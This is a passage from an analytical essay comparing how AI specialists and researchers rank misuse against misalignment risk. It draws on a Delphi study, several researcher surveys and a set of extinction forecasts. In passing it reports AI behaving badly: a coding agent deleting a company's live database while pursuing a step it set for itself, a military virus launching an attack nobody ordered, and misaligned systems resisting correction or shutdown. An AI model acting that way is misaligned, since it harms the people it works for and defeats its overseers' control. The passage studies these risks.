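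Some evidence supports this suspicion. Average severity fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, although the precautions against scams have little in common with those against pollution from data centres. The estimated chances of catastrophe fell less evenly. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the chance fell from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers, but only from 17% to 12% for environmental harm. The panel seems to have distinguished between risks to some extent, but a difference of one percentage point between the reductions for weapons and misalignment is too small to mean much.

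### Top concerns and how categories affect them

Panellists chose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and "loss of consensus reality" tied at 21.6%. Loss of consensus reality means that people no longer agree on basic facts because each sees different AI-generated misinformation.

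Misalignment was not in the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it. PPC Land reports 18%, but its article is unreliable on this question. It attributes the leading 27% to fraud and scams, while Saeri and colleagues attribute it to weapons and cyberattacks, and it lists "false information" where the study has "loss of consensus reality". Both percentages match the study's, so the errors seem to be in the labels. The 18% for misalignment is plausible, but less certain than the other figures.

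Probably only about 213 of the 272 specialists answered this question. No whole number of people out of 272 rounds to 21.6%, and 213 is the only total between 200 and 272 that fits all the percentages published for the top five. It is also almost exactly the number who finished all three rounds. If 213 people answered, 57 chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 38 or 39 chose misalignment.

Misuse has two more entries on the list, disinformation and fraud, so these two numbers alone don't show how misuse as a whole compares with misalignment. The published percentages give only a range for the share of people who chose at least one of the three misuse risks. That share would be lowest, at 26.8%, if everyone who chose disinformation or fraud also chose weapons. It would be highest, at 70.5% (26.8% + 22.1% + 21.6%), if nobody chose more than one misuse risk and fraud had the highest share it could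 have had. The next table applies the same reasoning to other groupings, taking 18% as the figure for misalignment.

| Chose at least one of these | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| The three misuse risks | 26.8% | 70.5% |
| Misalignment | 18% | 18% |
| Misalignment or dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 39.6% |
| The three misuse risks or dangerous capabilities | 26.8% | 92.1% |

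More panellists chose a misuse risk than chose misalignment alone, however much the misuse choices overlapped. This would hold even if PPC Land's figure were wrong, because at most 21.6% can have chosen misalignment. The order could reverse only if dangerous capabilities counted as misalignment and the panellists worried about misuse had mostly chosen the same entries. If choosing weapons and choosing disinformation were independent, about 43% would have chosen at least one of the two, which is already more than the highest possible share for misalignment and dangerous capabilities together.

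Dangerous capabilities don't seem to belong under misalignment either. Saeri and colleagues published five comments from panellists on this risk, and most mainly concern what people might do with AI. One panellist feared that it would help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons. Another cited casualties from AI-assisted drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, though the researchers' own rule places these under weapons. Five comments are not many, but the researchers selected them partly for being representative.

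These calculations regroup choices that people made from a list of 24 risks, and they might have chosen differently from a list that divided the risks differently. If the list had combined the three misuse risks, someone who chose all three would have had two choices left over and might have used one for misalignment. Some people who skipped the single broad entry for misalignment might also have chosen a narrower one, such as systems that deceive people or systems that resist being switched off.

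Some panellists probably expressed concern about misalignment by choosing related entries. One chose "multi-agent risks", which covers harm from AI systems interacting with each other, but described it as a failure to align AI with human values. Another chose misalignment, multi-agent risks and loss of human agency together, and thought that people might lose track of millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off. Votes for competition between developers may also reflect concern about misalignment, since an expert who thinks that a race will lead companies to release misaligned systems could reasonably choose competition. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an article from MIT Sloan, MIT's business school.

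A catastrophe from at least one of the three misuse risks must be at least as likely as one from weapons and cyberattacks alone, so their combined probability should be at least 21%, and possibly much more. Adding the three probabilities would overstate the total, because the same event could involve several of the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they think that catastrophes from different risks are likely to be correlated. Even so, combining the categories could not have narrowed misuse's lead unless the panel had answered inconsistently.

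### Reasons for and against a high misalignment rating

The panellists' comments help explain the numbers but do not show how many people held each view. The most alarmed panellists pointed to the pace of progress. One extrapolated from benchmarks that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. A misaligned system that capable could mount a long, sophisticated cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and the panellist thought developers would quite likely not notice the misalignment in time.

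Others pointed to gaps in what researchers understand and can control. They thought deception by AI systems was well demonstrated, but controls against it were not yet widely used. One noted that there was no unified theory of how goals emerge in these systems, which makes it hard to know how to prevent bad ones. Another linked misalignment to the difficulty of interpreting a model's internal workings, because nobody can tell whether a model is lying without knowing why it gave an answer.

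Some panellists doubted that AI systems have goals at all. One wrote that any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Another thought the leading companies might have systems that can form their own goals but would not release them. A more moderate group thought misalignment was unlikely to cause a disaster but could be "rapidly catastrophic" if it did.

The organisers passed some of these doubts back to the panel in an AI-generated summary, and one panellist replied by describing a coding agent that had deleted part of a company's live database while carrying out a task. The panellist argued that it did not matter whether the agent had goals in the human sense, because it was pursuing a step it had set for itself and its users did not want. The panellist added that the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem, and that an AI system running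 laboratory experiments might even create a dangerous virus while trying to solve a problem people had given it.

This reply is persuasive as a point about definitions. The description of misalignment that panellists saw does not require consciousness or a plan, so a panellist who rated misalignment low because machines have no desires of their own was answering a narrower question than the one asked. But the database example is weaker support for a high chance of catastrophe, since it cost a small company perhaps thousands of dollars. Extrapolating from that loss to a million deaths requires assuming that people will give such systems much more power without making them much more reliable.

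One panellist expected many narrow systems instead of a single superintelligent one. Each would be slightly misaligned and would optimise something like profit or the running of a power grid. The panellist thought these systems would cause many smaller economic and social harms, and so put more points on the middle of the scale than someone expecting either a well-behaved superintelligence or a disaster would.

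People who commented on misuse relied much more on past events. One had seen AI tools make cybercrime easier in security tests, and another wrote that cyberattacks already cost more each year than the threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, particularly for risks without a historical record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities. An average of 17% can come from a deeply split group. For example, the average would be about 17% if a quarter of the experts said 60% and the rest said 3%.

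### How firm the order is

The 95% intervals show roughly how much the averages depend on who was on the panel. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the answers and averaging each one. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the misalignment estimate of 17%.

The uncertainty in the gap between the two risks matters more than either interval alone. If answers about misalignment varied as much as those about dangerous capabilities, and different people rated misalignment and weapons, the four-point gap would have a margin of error of roughly eight points. Another panel of similar experts could plausibly have put weapons 12 points ahead or misalignment 4 points ahead. Some people rated both risks, which may make the true margin smaller, but probably not by enough to establish that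 experts rate weapons higher.

Partly different people rated each risk, and a larger panel would not fix that. If weapons experts exaggerated more than misalignment experts, the order could be wrong, and there is no direct way to check. The question about top concerns is a partial check, because everyone saw the same list. Weapons and cyberattacks still ranked ahead of misalignment, so differences between the groups of raters cannot fully explain the order.

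Most of the panel's self-declared misalignment experts probably left misalignment out of their top three concerns. About 46% of the panel claimed expertise in it, but only about 18% of those who answered the question on top concerns included it. The figures for weapons and cyberattacks were much closer, with 31% claiming expertise and 27% including them in their top three.

Self-selection probably affects the level of the ratings more than their order. If the volunteers were more worried about AI in general, they would rate both misuse and misalignment higher. The order would change only if the survey had attracted people who especially fear one of the two. The panel's make-up could have affected the order, since it had many academics and very few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, but the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

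### A million deaths or $100 billion

A more serious problem is that "catastrophic" covers very different events. The scale puts a loss of $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. An attack that killed 900,000 people but did limited other damage would be only "severe", one level below a wave of online fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. One panellist calculated that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

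The financial threshold probably favours misuse, because cybercrime can reach it without anything unprecedented happening. The panellist who called cyberattacks already catastrophic used a figure of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years, and another said the same about AI-assisted scams. Anyone who reasons like this should put nearly all 100 points on catastrophe. Ten such people among the 84 who rated weapons and cyberattacks would account for 12 of the 21 percentage points.

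Misalignment could also be expensive, and one panellist expected billions in losses from many small failures. But there is no existing total of such losses on which to base an estimate, so those who considered misalignment catastrophic seem more likely to have been thinking of mass deaths or a loss of control. The 21% for weapons and the 17% for misalignment may therefore refer to different kinds of disaster. If so, the panel could have judged misuse more likely to cross the threshold but still expected a misalignment catastrophe to do more harm.

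Saeri and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the scale. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The change left a $50 billion loss without a level. They accept that the entries on a given level may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on money because it is easy to count. They also suspect that people can picture a security disaster more easily than gradual social change. They argue that comparing 24 different risks requires a common scale, and that they adapted the best one they could find. They propose a separate Delphi study to improve it.

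In a further criticism, Vasco Grilo replied to Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the study, and wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and people might associate the risks with AI only because it is becoming part of everything. A panellist had similarly asked during the study whether "harm" meant total harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

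If the panel had estimated only the harm that AI adds, the ratings for weapons and cyberattacks would probably have fallen further than the rating for misalignment, and a four-point lead could have disappeared. All harm from misaligned AI requires AI, but criminals and armies were attacking computer networks and building weapons long before they had it, so some of the damage that panellists expected by 2030 would probably happen anyway.

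## What surveys of AI researchers found

Most people who publish research on AI do not specialise in its risks. Two large surveys with very different questions suggest that they too worry more about misuse than about misalignment. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers to name their biggest worry in their own words. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, asked researchers to rate a list of scenarios and estimate the chance of disaster.

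The apparent conflict between the two surveys on existential risk comes mostly from differences in their questions rather than in their respondents. Existential risk came up in only 3.4% of the London answers, while 38% to 51% of the AI Impacts respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 wave appears to be the latest with published results, so both surveys record opinions more than two years old.

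### Worries in researchers' own words

O'Donovan and colleagues started from 43,325 AI-related articles posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed a random selection of the authors and offered no payment. Of the 4,260 respondents they analysed, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

To sort the 3,718 free-text answers, the team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it did not help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drafted 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could receive up to three categories, but the published shares add up to about 137%, so most answers must have received only one. The table shows the categories most relevant to comparing misuse with misalignment.

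| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
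| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Human in the loop | Too little human oversight of decisions | 1.9% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

Malicious use came first. One respondent in that category was worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a superintelligent AI going rogue.

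Several categories include worries about misalignment. The team's example of existential risk is "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", which describes a misaligned system as clearly as anything under alignment and control. Between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers were about existential risk, alignment and control, or both, depending on how much the two categories overlap. Adding the last four rows of the table raises the maximum to 13.9%, though some of those answers probably had nothing to do with misalignment.

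Misuse still ranks ahead when all six misalignment categories are combined. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Subtracting overuse (3.3%) and uncritical use (3.0%) leaves at least about 18% for malicious use and misuse together. The ranking is less certain if "misuse" means honest mistakes, as the category's description suggests. Malicious use alone, at 10.6%, exceeds the two main misalignment categories but could be lower than all six combined.

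In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam accepts that subjective judgment shaped the coding. A different coder might well have moved a few dozen answers between neighbouring categories, but would have had to reclassify more than a hundred to close the gap between the malicious-use and alignment-and-control categories.

### What a low share leaves open

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise existential risks", and they present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. The conclusion holds if prioritising a risk means naming it first. It does not show that the other 97% consider the risk small, because a worry that everyone ranked a close second would score 0%. Reading the results that way would also imply that nearly 90% of researchers are untroubled by malicious use and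 93% by job losses, yet only 1.4% of answers said that nothing about AI was worrying.

The researchers' answers depended heavily on the question's format. When another question in the same survey asked them to pick negative impacts from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In the free-text answers, privacy drew only 4.0% and problems with training data 1.1%. The same people answered both questions in the same month, so many researchers can share a concern that few of them put first.

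Karanam also warns against relying on the figure for existential risk alone, since a larger group wrote about the control or alignment of future systems. Still, the numbers are low, and more researchers would have mentioned misalignment if most of them had considered it by far the greatest danger from AI.

### Belief in artificial general intelligence

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that it was, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. O'Donovan's team did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

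Of those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. These figures probably apply to each category separately, because a combined share would be hard to reconcile with the totals for the whole sample. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

The link makes sense because the worst misalignment scenarios need a system far more capable than those of 2024, and a researcher who doubts that anyone will build one has little reason to fear them. Criminals, by contrast, can misuse tools that already exist. Some of the gap might also arise because respondents could give only one worry, so doubters who named hype usually could not name another. But this can explain very little of the gap, since moving 8% of people from other worries to hype would cut a 5% share only to about 4.6%.

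The link may not be simple cause and effect. Believers were also more likely to worry about privacy (5% against 2%), which does not depend on AGI. Perhaps people who expect AI to become very powerful worry more about many of its effects. They are not pessimists in general, however, because they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Misalignment would not have ranked first even if every respondent had considered AGI inevitable. If they had all answered like the respondents who did hold that view, the share naming existential risk would have risen from 3.4% to about 5%, still half the share that named malicious use in the whole sample.

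### Ratings of eleven scenarios

In the AI Impacts survey, 1,345 of the 2,778 respondents, chosen at random, rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. The table ranks the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme". The second column is inferred from the wording of each scenario.

| Scenario | Type of risk | Substantial or extreme concern |
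|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | Mostly misuse | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | Misuse or misalignment | 79% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | Misuse | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | Structural | 71% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | Misuse | 73% |
| Biased AI makes unjust situations worse | Other | 30–71% |
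| A powerful AI's goals are not set right, causing a catastrophe | Misalignment | 30–71% |
| People spend less time with each other and more with AI | Other | 30–71% |
| Automation leaves most people economically powerless | Structural | 47% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | Misalignment | 30–71% |
| Automation makes it hard to find meaning in life | Other | 30–71% |

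Grace and colleagues give exact percentages for only six scenarios and show the others in a chart. The ranges follow from their statements that every scenario was above 30% and that the lowest of the top five was at 71%. They also reported, in the earlier version of the paper, that six scenarios worried more than half of respondents. Five of those six are the scenarios at 71% or above, so only one other scenario exceeded 50%, and at least one of the two misalignment scenarios did not.

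The fairest comparison is between dangerous groups making powerful tools and a powerful AI with wrongly set goals, because both are extreme scenarios. The misuse scenario leads by between 2 and 43 percentage points. Comparing wrongly set goals with deepfakes is less fair, because deepfakes were already common in 2023 and the misalignment scenario includes a catastrophe that has never happened. Grace and colleagues suggest, in comparing polls about unemployment, that people may express less concern about extreme versions of a risk because they consider them less likely. The same could apply to misalignment.

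The researchers also say their results cannot show whether respondents were rating how likely a scenario is or how bad it would be. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong thought the worries were "in all the wrong places", with deepfakes at the top.

Respondents can be concerned about a risk that few of them name in free-text answers. In London, only 4.0% of answers named alignment and control, but at least 30% of the AI Impacts respondents rated wrongly set goals as deserving substantial or extreme concern.

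Answers to other questions in the survey suggest why respondents ranked misalignment lower but did not dismiss it. When asked what the most advanced AI systems would be like in 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits that the typical respondent considered less likely than not. Many researchers therefore seem to expect ordinary misalignment but doubt the kind that could lead to a takeover.

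Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% considered it harder than other problems in AI. They generally did not consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers show that researchers took misalignment seriously, but they can't be used to rank it against misuse because the survey had no matching question about misuse.

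### The chance of human extinction

The most widely quoted results of the AI Impacts survey are respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each respondent received one of three questions about this chance.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
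| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The second question drew the highest answers, even though extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances of every kind, which would also include a terrorist's AI-designed virus. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022. Because respondents were assigned questions at random, the most likely explanation is that people give a danger a higher probability when a specific description makes it easier to imagine.

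The second question, about loss of control, comes close to asking about misalignment, but the survey had no question about the chance of extinction through deliberate misuse. If naming a mechanism raises the answer, a question about terrorists might also have produced a median above 5%. The 10% figure therefore shows that many researchers took loss of control seriously in 2023, but not that they considered it more dangerous than misuse.

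### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field looked for the reasons behind such disagreements by emailing survey invitations to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their familiarity with four AI safety ideas and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Of the respondents, 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21% said the same of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means of achieving them, such as staying switched on. It is one of the main arguments for expecting a misaligned system to resist control, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract overstates this unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of it.

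Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AI systems to be tools with no goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

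These differences depend on very few people. Only about 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so 15% of that group is four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A handful of safety researchers could produce much of this pattern, since they know the terms and are also the most worried. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

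Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance causes the lack of concern. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Russell on alignment. The fourth, meant as a neutral comparison, was a news article about blocking the malicious use of AI. Opinions moved slightly towards more concern, but the change could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects. The result does not support the idea that explaining the concepts would quickly change minds, though a short text is a weak test and only 87 people reached this stage.

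The much larger AI Impacts sample also points to a weak link between how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and how much risk they saw. Among those who had thought little about these effects, 34% gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. For those who had thought about them a lot, the published table gives 71%, which is hard to reconcile with 38% for the whole sample. This figure and the 41% printed above it seem to be swapped. Using 41% instead gives 38% for the two groups combined and a difference of only seven points between them.

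In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks of some kind, but Field did not ask them to compare misalignment with misuse. Some comments suggest that a person can doubt the risk of misalignment and still be alarmed about AI. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was unethical corporations rather than an evil AI, and another feared slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

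### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues regard the framing of the AI Impacts survey as a serious flaw. They object to its use of probabilities and point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. He feared that such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent existing problems.

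Katja Grace, who has led the AI Impacts surveys since 2016, replies that even rough guesses can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides whether to regulate a technology is already betting on what the technology will do.

The criticism is valid: the survey raises extinction with people who might never have mentioned it. But every survey question frames its subject in some way, including the London team's request for a single worry. Grace adds that half of the AI Impacts respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

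A second argument concerns who replied. Grace contrasts the AI Impacts survey's 15% response rate with 4% for the London survey, for which O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 15% includes anyone who answered a question, the 7.6% includes everyone who opened the London survey, and the 4% includes only the replies that the team analysed. Counting only completed surveys gives about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London.

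AI Impacts probably got a higher response rate because it offered each person $50 and sent more reminders. It also kept its invitations vague about the subject, so that people with strong views about risk would have less reason to reply. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did, and Grace has some evidence on this. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and so had little reason to seek out the survey, gave the same median of 5% for extinction as everyone else.

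Grace's defence of the numbers themselves is weaker. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, members of the public put the probability of extinction from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of low probabilities, such as the odds of dying by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same error, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That is a good reply to the idea that respondents were rounding up, but it does not help much if they had no settled number in mind and the format of the question supplied one.

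The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Grace lists as a limitation of the survey that it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and adds that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found essentially the same thing.

### Differences between people and differences between questions

Two results in the AI Impacts survey seem to conflict. Respondents ranked the two misalignment scenarios seventh and tenth out of eleven for extreme concern, yet about half of those asked gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome like extinction. Both results come from one group of researchers, so a difference between groups can't explain them. A researcher can, without contradiction, think deepfakes are nearly certain and extinction is 10% likely, and still worry more about deepfakes.

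The London survey reached a broader group of researchers, but seniority made little difference to the AI Impacts answers about extremely bad outcomes. Academics and industry researchers in the AI Impacts survey also gave the same median estimate for extinction. In the London survey, the share of researchers naming existential risk was similar in universities and companies.

Selective replies cannot explain the whole contrast either. If every researcher who ignored the AI Impacts invitation would have put the chance of extinction below 10%, the 47% of respondents who gave at least 10% on the most widely asked question would represent about 7% of everyone invited. That is still twice the share that named existential risk in London. The real figure is surely much higher, because the people who did not reply cannot all have put the chance below 10%.

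Comparisons within a single survey are better evidence of how researchers differ, since everyone answered the same question. The gap between researchers who believe in AGI and those who doubt it is a within-survey difference, as is the smaller and less certain gap between those who know safety concepts and those who do not. Opinions on AGI can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A survey in 2026 might find many more researchers who believe in AGI, and so more who rank misalignment first.

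The order of the two risks has been more consistent across surveys than the size of the gap between them. Misuse ranked above misalignment in both free-text answers and ratings, which came from overlapping but different groups of researchers, and also among the 272 risk specialists. The gap ranged from more than two to one in the London answers to possibly as little as two points for the closest pair of AI Impacts scenarios. A single survey could settle how much of this variation comes from the question format by randomly giving half of its respondents the open question and the other half the list.

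## How the ranking changes with the kind of harm

In the surveys, specialists and AI researchers ranked misuse above misalignment, but the questions were mostly about harms that humanity would survive. Misalignment tends to rank higher as the harm becomes larger and harder to undo, and it ranks first in some well-known estimates of the risk of human extinction. There is less evidence for this reversal than for the ranking on smaller harms, because the largest set of extinction forecasts does not separate misuse from misalignment.

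### Size, type and recovery

Both misuse and misalignment could cause harm on any scale. The table gives examples of both, some invented and others based on scenarios that forecasters and commentators have described.

| Harm | Through misuse | Through misalignment | Could people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small harms | Criminals run thousands of scams with cloned voices | A lending system marks down applicants from one group | Mostly |
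| A million deaths | An attacker uses AI to help make and release a pathogen | A system shuts down power grids while pursuing its goal | Society could, though the victims could not |
| Permanent loss of freedom | A ruler uses AI to find and crush all opposition | Systems that run the economy and government stop obeying people | Perhaps never |
| Extinction | An attacker releases pathogens meant to kill everyone | A system removes people as a threat, or uses up what they need to live | No |

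Small harms add up. One scam or unfair loan decision affects a single household, but software can repeat either thousands of times a day.

A million deaths would take a longer chain of events. An attacker with a pathogen has to obtain or design it, produce enough of it, and release it before anyone intervenes, and it then has to spread faster than doctors can contain it. AI could help with several of these steps, but it could also help the doctors. A misaligned system could cause the deaths without anyone intending them, but the developers would have to miss the fault, someone would have to give the system access to something vital, and the operators would have to fail to stop it in time.

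The ranking may also depend on what people lose, such as money or civil rights. Misuse probably ranks most clearly above misalignment for financial harm, because fraud and cybercrime are already large industries. The ranking is less clear for civil rights, because government surveillance is misuse under most definitions, but a biased lending system is misaligned under DeepMind's definition.

Harm to political freedom is the hardest kind to compare with the others. The Delphi study's severity scale put "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong closer to 100 million. If so, the scale understates the worst outcome of an AI-assisted seizure of power, which many people would call misuse.

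Whether people can recover matters most for the largest harms. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) gives thresholds for a "global catastrophe" that include 10 million deaths and the death of a tenth of humanity. Either would be among the worst events in history, but billions of people would survive and could rebuild.

### An example with two thresholds

Changing the threshold can reverse a ranking even if nobody changes their mind about any risk. Suppose an expert gives the following invented chances for this century, where each risk leads to at most one of the two outcomes.

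| Outcome | Deaths | Chance from misuse | Chance from misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large disaster | 5 million | 10% | 2% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 0.01% | 1% |

At a threshold of one million deaths, both outcomes in the table count, and misuse is more likely than misalignment (10.01% against 3%). Only the bottom row counts for extinction, where misalignment is 100 times as likely as misuse.

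Expected deaths combine the two rows:

- Misuse: 10% × 5 million + 0.01% × 8 billion = 0.5 million + 0.8 million = 1.3 million
- Misalignment: 2% × 5 million + 1% × 8 billion = 0.1 million + 80 million = 80.1 million

Misalignment is about 60 times worse by this measure, and nearly all of the difference comes from the 1% chance of extinction. If that chance were 0.01%, misalignment would account for 0.9 million expected deaths and misuse would rank first again. The ranking therefore depends on whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.01%, and the probability of such an unusual event is hard for anyone to judge.

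*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the website AI as Normal Technology, argues that governments should not rely on such probabilities. That argument is a good reason to distrust a precise total like 80.1 million, but a weaker reason to leave extinction out of the comparison, since leaving it out amounts to setting its probability at zero.

Expected deaths also leave out some serious harms, such as a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody. They don't count the people who would never be born after an extinction, and giving those people weight would put misalignment even further ahead in this example.

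### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used two thresholds like these. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100. The table shows their median forecasts, taken from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast to show roughly what share of catastrophes would end in extinction.

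| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophes ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |

The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. They considered AI more likely than engineered pathogens to cause either, by a factor of less than three for catastrophe and 38 for extinction. These ratios are rough, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. Still, the differences are large, and they suggest that superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was unusually likely to end in extinction.

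The forecasters estimated the chance that "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction" or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The question did not separate misuse from misalignment, so their estimates do not show that misalignment outranks misuse. The forecasters discussed both, and some of their scenarios combined them. One team imagined a military that builds a self-improving computer virus to start a nuclear war against an enemy. The virus passes its test and then launches a real attack that nobody ordered.

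The forecasts for engineered pathogens don't measure AI misuse either. A laboratory could engineer a pathogen without AI. A pandemic caused by a pathogen that terrorists designed with AI could belong in both rows. Bridget Williams, who summarised the tournament's biological forecasts, suggests some experts may have been thinking of an AI system that releases a pathogen itself.

The experts on biological risk gave a 1.01% chance of extinction from engineered and natural pathogens combined, compared with 0.012% among superforecasters. The AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI, which is only about three times the biological experts' estimate for pathogens. But just seven biological experts answered, and the organisers recruited some experts through groups that work on existential risk, which probably made the panel more worried than the field at large.

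The forecasts also came from different procedures. Participants debated the AI questions but answered the pathogen questions in a separate survey without discussion, because the organisers worried that written reasons might contain dangerous information. The AI experts' figure is also uncertain. The five who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median of only 0.24% for extinction, though five people is a small sample.

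Other estimates refer to misalignment more directly. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 10% for "unaligned artificial intelligence" and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. The 3.3% includes pandemics that involve no AI, so the risk from AI misuse alone would be lower. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1.9% chance that an AI failure would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100, and 0.17% for a biological disaster of that size. Neither comparison covers every form of misuse, but both put misalignment well ahead of biological attacks, the form that people most often suggest could cause extinction.

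### The argument from extinction

The case for putting misalignment first when only extinction counts rests on four premises:

1. Very few people who might misuse AI want everyone dead.
2. Anyone who did would struggle to reach everyone, and a small number of survivors could rebuild.
3. Developers may build AI systems that are powerful enough to overcome humanity and have goals that nobody intended.
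4. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, so people might never be able to undo the damage.

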